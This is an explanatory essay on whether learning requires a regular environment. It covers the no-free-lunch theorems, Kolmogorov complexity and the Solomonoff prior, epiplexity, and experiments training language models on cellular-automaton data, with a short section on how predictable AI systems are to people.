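# Does Intelligence Require a Regular Environment, and How Does Environmental Diversity Limit Prediction?

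## What is a regular environment, and what is the dispute about?

Learning is the use of past experience to act or predict better in new cases. A child learns which dogs bite. A language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a given passage, learns which words tend to follow which. Past experience helps only if new cases resemble earlier ones in some relevant way, which is the basis for the old claim that learning works only where the world repeats itself. The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results in computer science, give this claim a mathematical form.

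Sceptics about general-purpose learners grant that much of the world repeats itself but doubt that the repeating part is enough. Outcomes also depend on circumstances that almost never occur and on local conditions where knowledge from elsewhere misleads, and the sceptics think there are too many of both for any learner to master. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Irreducible Detail* that the world is full of detail that no compact theory will capture. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in an essay on Edge's website (2023), proposed an "iron law" of intelligence: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others".

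The claim and the counterclaim are compatible. Hardly anyone thinks that a learner could do much with pure noise, or that the world is pure noise. The disagreement is about how much success depends on patterns that recur across many settings, and how much on rare and local detail. If it depends mostly on recurring patterns, a learner with enough experience of ordinary cases will cope with most new ones, whereas if it depends mostly on rare and local detail, more experience of ordinary cases adds little.

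### Simple, regular, stable and uniform

A learner's *environment* is everything outside the learner that produces its observations and responds to its actions. For a language model, this includes its training text and the tasks and tools that people give it. A *regularity*, or *structure*, is a pattern that makes it possible to predict one part of an environment from another. "Regular" differs in meaning from "simple", "stable" and "uniform", though people often treat it as a synonym for them. A town's bus service illustrates the differences.

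Suppose the timetable fills three hundred pages, with special times for market days, school holidays and the factory's late shift, and the drivers follow it to the minute. The service is regular, because a rider who has the timetable and knows the date can predict every departure, but it is not simple, because no short description would reproduce the timetable.

Now suppose the timetable is one line long, with a bus every ten minutes on every route, but the company changes the interval each spring without notice. This service is simple, and it is regular within any one year. But it lacks *stability*, the persistence of the same regularities over time, so a rider who relies on what she learned last year will miss her bus.

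An environment is uniform to the extent that its situations are alike, whereas stability is about change over time. If route 4 has run every ten minutes for decades and route 9 once an hour, the bus service is stable but not uniform, and a habit that suits one route fails on the other. The opposite of uniformity is *diversity*, or *variety*, which means the number of different situations an environment contains and how much they differ. A *niche* is a setting with its own local regularities, where what works may not work elsewhere. For example, a village is a niche if bus drivers there stop wherever a passenger waves, but drivers in the town centre do not.

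A bus service can also be simple, stable and uniform but barely regular. If buses arrive at random, averaging six an hour on every route and in every year, the service can be described in one sentence, is the same at every stop and never changes. A rider can learn the average wait, but knowing when the last bus came doesn't help her predict when the next one will.

A *rare factor* is a circumstance that seldom occurs but changes the outcome, or the right action, when it does. For example, a marathon might close the high street and disrupt a normally punctual bus service. One marathon hardly affects a rider's yearly average, but a thousand different kinds of disruption would spoil a tenth of all journeys if each affected one journey in ten thousand and no two coincided. The *long tail* is the set of these rare kinds of case, which together make up a sizeable share of all cases.

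### Three sequences of sixteen bits

A single sentence can describe how the random buses run, but no short description gives their actual arrival times. We can state this difference exactly using strings of zeros and ones.

| Sequence | Source | Can a learner predict the next bit? | Shortest program, if the sequence ran to 16 million bits | Anything to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | all zeros | yes, at once | very short | almost nothing |
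| 0110100110010110 | a short rule | yes, with the rule | very short | a little: the rule |
| 1001011100011010 | coin flips | no, half of all guesses fail | about 16 million bits | almost nothing |

The middle sequence is built by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far with each digit flipped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. The seventeenth digit is therefore 1. Counting digits would not reveal the rule, since the middle sequence and the coin flips both contain eight zeros and eight ones.

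A fair coin produces each of the three strings with the same probability, 1 in 65,536, so probability does not distinguish them. They differ in how much they can be compressed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with similar strings. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and regular data have short programs. Sixteen bits are too few to show the contrast, because a command that prints sixteen digits is about as short as any rule, and changing the programming language can shift the complexity by a constant amount. At sixteen million bits, the programs for the zeros and for the flipping rule need little more than a new stopping point. The coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one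 string in a million has a program at least twenty bits shorter than the string.

Whether a sequence contains anything worth learning is a separate question. Finzi and his co-authors take the shortest description of the data that a learner with limited computing time could use, and split it into a program that captures the pattern and the remaining bits that the program cannot predict. They call the length of the program "epiplexity". For the zeros, both parts are tiny. For the coin flips, the unpredictable part is as long as the data, but the program is still tiny because it only has to state that every string is equally likely. So a perfectly predictable environment and a perfectly unpredictable one can have equally little to learn. The flipping rule offers only slightly more, because a learner that has found the rule has learned everything there is. Finzi and colleagues' examples of data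 with much more to learn include the inner workings of an algorithm and pictures of animals, in which distant parts depend on one another in many ways. Shuffling the pixels of such a picture leaves the file the same size but destroys the learnable structure.

The limit on computing time matters because a learner may be unable to find a regularity within that time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks like coin flips. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved it, that some generators produce output that no predictor can predict with a realistic amount of computing time. Such output has a short description but is still useless to any learner that lacks the key. An environment can therefore be regular in principle but irregular for a particular learner, and whether learning works depends on regularity for the learner.

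### Why expect the next case to resemble the last?

Other rules also fit the sixteen digits of the middle sequence, and the seventeenth need not follow any of them. In his 1748 chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume raised this difficulty about all conclusions from experience. The bread we ate in the past nourished us, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Arguing from the first statement to the second requires the premise that cases we have not observed resemble those we have, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Logic cannot prove this premise, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that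 the future will be like the past, so the proof would be circular. Hume concluded that we expect heat from a flame because of custom, not reasoning, though he did not suggest that anyone should give up the habit.

Hume's doubt extends to both "future times" and "other objects", so the principle he questioned covers both stability and uniformity. Engineers face the same doubt on a smaller scale. *Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Finzi and colleagues note that much of learning theory concerns error on a fixed distribution of cases. There, the Uniformity Principle is a mathematical assumption, which a distribution shift violates.

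William Benzon, a scholar of literature and cognition, began thinking about the world's learnability while wondering why GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn so much from text. He argues that the world did not have to be learnable, but that we and most other animals would not exist if it weren't. He concludes that the world must be learnable, and that the senses and movements of its creatures must fit its structure.

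Anyone able to ask why the world has regularities must live in a world that has them, so it is no coincidence that we find some. This also makes the success of language models less surprising. People who live among regularities write texts that reflect them, and a program can learn some of that structure from the texts without direct contact with the world.

This argument does not answer Hume. Our survival required the environment to be regular in the past, but that does not imply it will be regular in the future. The premise that living things cannot last in chaos is also inferred from experience, which is the kind of inference Hume questioned.

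Benzon's observation also leaves open how much regularity there is. A bacterium can get by on very little. It swims towards higher concentrations of food, and where it finds no gradient it tumbles at random until it meets one. A world might be regular enough for bacteria, or for farmers, even if nobody in it could predict a share price or the course of an illness in detail. Survival does not always require learning either, since inherited reflexes can suffice when conditions stay stable for long enough. The argument therefore supports only the claim that the world has some coarse regularities that matter for survival, which both sides of the dispute already accept.

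### Two meanings of predictability

"Predictability" may refer to how well a learner can predict its world, or to how well people can predict the learner.

A large study of American children gives a measure of the first. Hundreds of researchers built algorithms to predict a child's average school grade at fifteen from 12,942 survey items collected between birth and age nine. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best algorithm scored 0.19. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed forty of the families to find out why. They divide prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the error that would remain with unlimited data and the best possible use of the given inputs: children with identical survey answers still go on to get different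 grades. *Learning error* is the error that more data or a better learning method could remove, and it comes from the gap between the algorithm's prediction and the true average for children with those answers. When one measures error by its square, the parts add up exactly:

> expected squared error = average variance of outcomes among cases with identical inputs + average squared gap between the prediction and the true mean for those cases

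One boy, whom the study calls Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother found out and ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. A girl, Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died, and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles's move and the death of Bella's father both happened after the last survey that the algorithms could use, so no better method could have taken them into account.

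Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such error irreducible. They argue that it is irreducible only relative to the information at hand, that a new measurement may make part of it learnable, and that nobody can know how much true randomness would remain in the end. Their warning about the word is fair, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lundberg and colleagues also hold that irreducible error can fall if the task changes, for instance through new inputs. That is why the definition includes the phrase "given inputs".

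*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the second meaning as the extent to which people can anticipate key measurable outcomes of AI systems, such as performance and safety. This differs from reliability because a failure can be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger could check a map before deciding whether to get in. Another's depends on fog. For two others, no simple function of bends and fog separates good trips from bad ones, and there may be no pattern at all.

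A system may do well in the first sense and badly in the second. A language model might predict the next word of unfamiliar text extremely well, yet answer 625 of a thousand questions correctly, with its mistakes scattered across short and long, easy and hard questions. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses the term "assessor" for a function that estimates the probability that a model will answer each question correctly. For this model, an assessor can do no better than estimate 0.625 for every question. If the model had instead answered the 625 shortest questions correctly and missed the rest, its average would be the same, but an assessor could predict every result from the question's length.

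*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a weaker standard. It counts an AI system as "weakly predictable" in altered circumstances if an observer can rule out at least one decision because a particular alternative would rank higher for the system under every model of the world it might have. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how well users feel they can tell what a system will do, though they could be mistaken.

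The two meanings are connected because a deployed learner is part of its overseers' environment. If it responds closely to its circumstances, its behaviour will vary with them. To predict that behaviour, overseers have to know how the learner responds to each kind of circumstance and which circumstances it will meet, including rare ones.

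## Can anything be learned in a world without regularities?

By the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner that assumes nothing about its world in advance has no reason to prefer one learning method to another. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, David Wolpert (1996) compared methods by their mistakes on cases outside the training data. Loosely speaking, he proved that for any methods A and B, there are as many possible worlds in which A makes fewer such mistakes as worlds in which B does. For example, cross-validation is the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Over all possible worlds, it does no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one with the most errors.

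### Eight kinds of oatmeal

A small case is enough to show why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose that these features settle whether a bowl tastes good, and that a learner has tasted five kinds, all bad. It must now predict the other three. One learner expects more of the same and predicts "bad" each time. A contrarian predicts "good" each time. The five tastings leave eight possibilities for the untried kinds:

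| True taste of the three untried kinds | Correct predictions, "more of the same" | Correct predictions, contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| all bad | 3 | 0 |
| one good, two bad (three ways) | 2 each | 1 each |
| two good, one bad (three ways) | 1 each | 2 each |
| all good | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

If all eight possibilities are equally likely, both learners average 50%, and no learner can do better, because any prediction about an untried kind is right in only four of the eight possibilities. The result doesn't depend on the first five bowls being bad. Five tastings can turn out in 32 ways, and each leaves eight possibilities for the other three kinds, so the average is 50% over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds. With more than two labels the average is lower. A learner that has to name one of ten digits, for example, gets 90% of unseen cases wrong on average.

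The result depends on which cases count and how predictions are scored. Wolpert counts only unseen cases, whereas most of learning theory also counts familiar ones, which a learner can memorize. He also scores each prediction as right or wrong. Under other scoring rules, such as squared error, Wolpert found that some methods do beat others on average. For example, if the true answers are random zeros and ones, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 without having learned anything, while one that answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

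### Why the average is mostly noise

This proof depends on the assumption that all eight possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, every untried kind has a 50% chance of tasting good whatever the tastings showed, so the tastings give no information about it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, on the same assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

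The result changes if the learner knows that taste depends on at most one feature. Only eight of the 256 labellings then fit: always good, always bad, and two for each feature, such as "good if hot" and "good if cold". Any two of these rules agree on at most four kinds of oatmeal, so tasting any five kinds leaves only one possible rule, and the learner can predict the other three kinds perfectly. As the number of features grows, the share of labellings that fit this assumption shrinks toward zero. With twenty yes-or-no features, only 42 of the 2 to the power of 1,048,576 labellings fit.

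Longer and more intricate rules are also scarce. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n−k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of its shortest program, then for a uniformly random string

> P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

For k = 20 the bound is 1 in 524,288, and each further bit halves it. So an average over all possible data sets is almost entirely an average over data with no pattern.

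Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. It concerns a model that assigns probabilities to labels, and it measures the model's error by cross-entropy: the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The unit is the nat. Suppose that n cases have uniformly random labels from C classes. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

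> cross-entropy ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the model and c is a small constant. The proof uses the model as a compression tool. Someone who has the inputs and the model can store the labels by spending few bits where the model was confident and right, and more where it was wrong. But random labels hardly ever compress by more than a few bits, so the model cannot save many more bits on the labels than its own description takes up.

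For example, suppose there are two classes, a million random labels and a model of 10,000 bits. Pure guessing has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With δ = 0.01, the bracket is about 10,033 bits, ignoring c, so the model can reach 0.686 nats at best. That means giving the correct label a typical probability of 50.35% instead of 50%. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, the bound applies to the cases the model was trained on. A model can achieve this small improvement by memorising some labels, and a model of a million bits could memorise them all, but this would not help with new cases.

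### How compressible are real data?

The theorem also implies that if a model of modest size clearly beats guessing on a large data set, the labels must be compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used this result to test whether real data resemble the noise that dominates the average.

The first test used no model, only the ordinary compression program bzip2. It reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. Shuffling the data first increased this to 836.7 megabytes. Shuffling destroys the order of the text, so much of the saving came from that order, and a wasteful file format alone cannot explain it. The gap was smaller for speech recordings, which compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in their original order and 9.69 when shuffled. If the review file were a uniformly random draw, the probability of compressing it this far would be below 1 in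 10 to the power of a billion.

They then compressed the class labels in tables of data from many fields. They trimmed the classes in each table to equal size, so that a dominant class could not make the task easy, and trained small neural networks to predict each row's class. They added up the bits for the network's compressed parameters, for its code (about 2.5 kilobytes) and for correcting its errors. On most tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. The method also compressed the labels of two standard collections of small photographs, one with ten classes and one with a hundred.

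Another experiment deliberately mismatched learner and data. Convolutional networks are built for images: they look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat every part of the picture alike. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column, where being neighbours means nothing. The networks still predicted well. A standard bound accounts for most of their performance:

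> error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If a model can be described in 10,000 bits and is trained on a million cases, then with 99% probability it will do at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new cases from the same source than on its training cases. With 10,000 training cases the bound is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. The bound shows that a short description is enough for good generalisation, even in a network designed for something else. It is weaker evidence that networks find short descriptions by themselves, because the experimenters trained these networks under restrictions that made them easy to compress.

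Their tests on language models bear on that more directly. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had trained on human writing, where simple sequences are presumably common, so the researchers also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. They had it generate 100,000 sequences of a hundred bits and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated.

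| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bits | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle size | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The untrained models' difference from chance is statistically highly significant but very small. The mean understates their bias toward the simplest sequences, which they produced far more often than complex ones in a test with ten-bit sequences. Still, nearly all of the shift in the table came with training. Most of these models' bias toward simple sequences thus seems to come from the text they were trained on, which is evidence that the text is regular.

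People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the choice of learner can be automated. Someone could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back cases, and with 99% probability the chosen model's measured error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new cases from the same source. They concede that nobody can prove facts about real data sets mathematically, so their findings may not hold for every real data set.

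### What makes the physical world learnable

Wolpert had already concluded, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who fits a model to data and then relies on it assumes something about the physical universe. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, try to identify the properties of the universe that make this assumption work.

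A grey image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256 to the power of a million forms. A complete table of how likely each form is to show a cat would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe, yet networks with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs. Lin and colleagues explain this by pointing to three features of physical laws that shrink the problem, which they illustrate with a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. The logarithm of a recording's probability can be written as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times some product of pressure readings, and in general there is no limit to the number of terms.

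Physical laws tend to be of *low order*, meaning that the products typically involve only two to four quantities. If products of two are enough, a recording of 1,000 readings needs 501,501 coefficients. *Locality* means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 coefficients remain. *Symmetry* means that a law keeps the same form under some change, here a shift in time. Three coefficients are then enough for a recording of any length, because the same ones apply at every moment.

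Lin and colleagues add that complicated things in nature form in steps. A picture of a cat depends on the animal's shape and posture, then on the light and the camera angle, and each step is fairly simple. A network with many layers can undo such steps one by one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise argues that locality and compositionality (building wholes from parts) are the key principles behind deep learning.

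This explains how a small network could represent the patterns in physical data, but not why training finds them, a question Lin and colleagues leave aside. They also warn that a simple law can produce a very complicated data set if some quantities go unrecorded or the instrument scrambles them. For text, music and drawings, they say only that they expect what people make to be more like nature than like noise.

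Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that photographs and other images are learnable because they have specific statistical properties. Brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and this pattern looks much the same at every scale, as physicists found in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Few pictures fall halfway between a cat and a dog. Batterman and Woodward also find correlations among three or more pixels that no set of pairwise correlations captures, so the pairwise simplification that works for the microphone is too crude for photographs. They report that current network designs can fail on data without this kind of structure. Learning therefore depends on which regularities an environment has, as well as on whether it has any.

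### Occam's razor as a starting assumption

Lattimore and Hutter look for an assumption that favours structure of every kind, without assuming locality or any other particular feature. They take it from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff made precise in 1964. If a universal computer, one that can run any program, receives random bits as input, a given program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The *Solomonoff prior* of a string is the total probability of the programs that output it. A program ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable, so "always blue" is favoured over "blue until tomorrow, then green", at least on a computer that needs extra bits to specify the date. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the prior as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to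 keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that if problems occur with these probabilities, some learner does better than 50% on unseen cases. They call this result "extremely weak", since the advantage may be tiny. Their stronger result concerns a learner that always adopts the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen. When it has seen a small random share of a large set of cases, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

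> 2 × (complexity of the true rule in bits) / (number of labelled cases)

With a rule of 5,000 bits and a million labelled cases, the error would be about 1%. The labelled cases must be chosen at random, because a learner that sees only part of even a very simple world can get the rest wrong. Lattimore and Hutter imagine sixteen inputs, from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels, all zeros, concludes that the label is always zero and gets every remaining case wrong. If coin tosses had decided which labels it saw, it would probably have found the rule.

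No computer can run this learner, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that every predictor a computer can run fails on some regular sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by computing, at each step, the probabilities the predictor gives to 0 and 1, and making the next bit one to which it gave no more than 50%. The sequence is perfectly regular, since a program generates it, but this predictor never learns it. Another predictor that contained the generating program would get every bit right.

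### Does the preference for simplicity assume what it should prove?

A critic can object that this reasoning is circular. The no-free-lunch theorems raise the question of why unseen cases should follow the pattern of seen ones, and using the Solomonoff prior means giving such patterns more weight from the start. Lattimore and Hutter admit that simplicity is a bias, but they call it universal because it favours no kind of structure over another.

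Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that even this is doubtful, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In an ordinary language, a string of endless zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones. But one can design a language in which the reverse is true, and a learner that uses it may see ten zeros and expect a one. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer that priors based on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. Neth replies that this agreement is guaranteed only for the ideal priors, which are uncomputable. The approximations a real machine could run do not always converge, so defenders must give up either guaranteed agreement or a usable method.

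Wolpert put the burden of proof on users of a learning method, who must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has this backwards, because giving every labelling equal weight also assumes something about the world, namely that it is noise, and Wolpert gives no good reason for that assumption. Without it, only a weaker theorem holds, that every method which works from data alone fails in some situation where another such method succeeds. They conclude that a method needs a justification only relative to the assumptions of each application. A learner who assumes that taste depends on one feature has good reason to trust the method that worked in the oatmeal example, but whether that assumption is true depends on the oatmeal.

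Preferring simple rules can make predictions worse, even though it helps in a regular world and does no harm in a world of noise, where every method averages 50%. In the oatmeal table, if all three untried kinds taste good, the contrarian is right every time and the believer in simple patterns is wrong every time. The mathematics doesn't rule out such worlds, so we can't defend simplicity by saying that it may help and can't hurt, an argument similar in spirit to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction.

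The objection therefore defeats any claim to have justified induction without assumptions. It also applies to Goldblum and colleagues' measurements, which describe data that people have already collected. Extending them to future data requires the step that Hume questioned. But the objection does not refute the conditional claim that if an environment has simple regularities, a learner that prefers simple rules can find them from suitable examples.

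### How much regularity, and for how long?

The theorems establish that learning requires some regularity, but a world can be nearly incompressible and still be learnable. Suppose binary labels follow a rule 60% of the time and break it at random otherwise. A million such labels still take about 971,000 bits to store, less than 3% fewer than pure noise, yet someone who knows the rule can predict six labels in ten correctly.

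The theorems also do not show that the regularity must be stable. Suppose people prefer hot oatmeal in winter and cold oatmeal in summer. A learner that ignores the season will find the labels inconsistent, but one that has the season as a fourth feature can find a short rule, even though what counts as good oatmeal changes twice a year. The guaranteed bound on a network's error on new cases does depend on stability, because it holds only if those cases come from the same source as the training data. But this does not prove that learning is impossible without stability.

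## How much structure should training data have?

A model learns almost nothing from an endless string of zeros or from coin flips, because it masters the zeros at once and never gets better at predicting the flips. Training can give a model skills that carry over to other tasks only if the data contains patterns that the model has not found yet but can find.

This suggests that the best level of complexity lies somewhere between order and noise. The computer scientist Christopher Langton argued in 1990 that simple systems can carry out complex computations at the "edge of chaos", the transition between order and chaos. Researchers have since trained language models on artificial data, whose complexity they can control, to test whether intermediate complexity is also best for learning.

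### One model for each rule

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. In the elementary kind, the grid is a single row, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Only 88 of them differ by more than a mirror image or a swap of the two digits. The eight outcomes, read as a binary number, give a rule its name:

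| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what happens to a random starting row. Under Class I rules, all cells soon become alike. Class II rules produce simple repeating patterns. Under Class III rules, the row keeps changing chaotically, with no visible repetition. Class IV rules produce intricate structures that are neither repetitive nor chaotic. Rule 110 belongs to Class IV, and with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation.

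In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of a selection of these rules. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random row, cut out windows of 60 steps by 100 cells, and trained the model to predict the row one or five steps ahead. Every round of training started from a new random row, so the model always had fresh data. They then froze the model's inner layers and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. Differences between models on those tasks therefore had to come from the automaton each had learned.

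In the easy reasoning task, small squares change colour in a fixed order and the model has to continue the sequence. In the hard one, larger shapes change colour, turn by 90 degrees and shift position all at once. The third task is to predict the next move in chess games between players rated 2,200 or higher. Most models eventually came close to perfect on the reasoning tasks, so Zhang and his co-authors compared how quickly they learned. They defined *efficiency* as 1 divided by the number of epochs, or rounds of training, that a model needs to reach 80% accuracy, so a model that needs 50 epochs has an efficiency of 0.02. For chess, they compared final accuracy.

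They measured the complexity of each rule's output mainly by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence and is higher when the sequence is less repetitive. Models trained on more complex output tended to do better on all the tasks. The correlation was 0.73 for easy reasoning, 0.39 for hard reasoning, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for the strategy game Nim, all statistically significant. Based on the squared correlations, complexity accounts for about 54% of the variation between models in easy reasoning, but only 15% in hard reasoning and 19% in chess.

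### Is there a best intermediate level?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models perform best when trained on data of intermediate complexity, and worse when the data become too chaotic. They cite the models trained on three chaotic rules (105, 146 and 150), which did worse on hard reasoning and chess, and the models trained on Class IV rules, which did best at chess.

Their statistics don't establish that performance peaks and then falls as complexity increases. A positive correlation means that performance tends to rise with complexity, and on average models trained on the chaotic and complex classes both did better on the reasoning tasks than those trained on the two simple ones. Showing a peak would require testing whether a curve that rises and then falls fits better than one that only rises. They also calculated a distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships but doesn't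 distinguish a hump from a steady climb. The researchers picked out the three chaotic rules as exceptions after seeing the results, and with scatter this wide some models will do badly by chance. The chess result also rests on only about 34 models, judging by its correlation of 0.44 and reported p-value of 0.0097. The experiment is good evidence that very simple data are poor training material, but only weak evidence that chaotic data are too.

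The three rules that Zhang and colleagues suggest are "too random to predict" are deterministic, and each fits in eight bits like every other elementary rule. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are 1, and Rule 105 gives the opposite. If the cells are random, knowing any two of the three doesn't help predict the outcome, so a model that has found only part of the rule can do no better than guess. That may be why some learners fail on such rules. If so, the difficulty depends on how the learner searches as well as on the data.

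When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows in time but left each row intact, models took far longer to learn the easy reasoning task, and some never reached 80%. The way one row leads to the next therefore mattered, not just the complexity of each row. The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its input. Only the latest row is needed to predict the next one, yet models trained on complex rules gave more weight to the last ten rows than models trained on simple rules did, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers conjecture that these models found a more elaborate solution than the eight-bit rule, and that this solution is what transferred. That is plausible, but a correlation across models is not enough to establish that attending to earlier rows caused the better results.

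### Structure and apparent randomness

Lempel–Ziv complexity is a poor scale for finding the best training data, because coin flips score near the top. It adds together the patterns in a sequence and the noise. Epiplexity, the measure from Finzi and colleagues, counts only the patterns. Formally, take all programs that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

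> length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

For the chosen program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the unpredictable remainder. Epiplexity is low for both zeros and coin flips. If models benefit from epiplexity in their training data, their performance should rise and then fall as the data move from perfect order to pure noise, which would explain why an intermediate level works best.

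Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the way a neural network learns. The simplest method uses the loss curve, which plots the network's prediction error during training. If the error is in bits, it tells how many bits it would take to record each new piece of data with the network's help. The error that remains at the end of training is the part the network could not learn to predict. The area between the curve and that final level is a rough measure of what the network absorbed. Three invented cases, each with a million bits of data, show the arithmetic:

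| Data | Error per bit during training | Area above the final level (structure) | Area below it (apparent noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | falls from 1 to 0 within 100 bits | under 100 bits | 0 |
| Coin flips | stays at 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 bits |
| Patterned but noisy | falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 | 200,000 bits | 600,000 bits |

This method is crude, partly because a badly tuned network that learns slowly will produce a larger area without learning more. A more rigorous method uses two networks, a teacher and a student, and adds up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's throughout training.

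Finzi and colleagues use such measurements to explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images does. The total amount of information in a data set is a poor guide to how well training on it transfers. For example, a configuration file full of random passwords and identifiers contains a lot of information but almost nothing to learn. They also warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because a network may extract a lot of structure that the task doesn't need.

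The time limit T makes epiplexity depend on the learner. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a few lines of code determine everything that happens. A learner with unlimited computing power would need only that code, because it could simulate every cell. A limited learner cannot do this, but it can learn which shapes persist, travel across the grid and interact in predictable ways. It may therefore end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned only from the rules of the game and its own play. The rules and the learning method are both short, but the trained network is large.

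The order of the data can also affect how easy they are to learn. Suppose each line of a file contains two large prime numbers and their product. If the primes come first, the learner can multiply them to predict the product. But if the product comes first, the learner has to factor it to predict the primes, and no known method does this quickly on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers. The effect is milder in English text, which language models learn better from left to right than backwards. A harder order can still be better for training. Finzi and colleagues found that some orderings raised a model's error on the training data but improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks.

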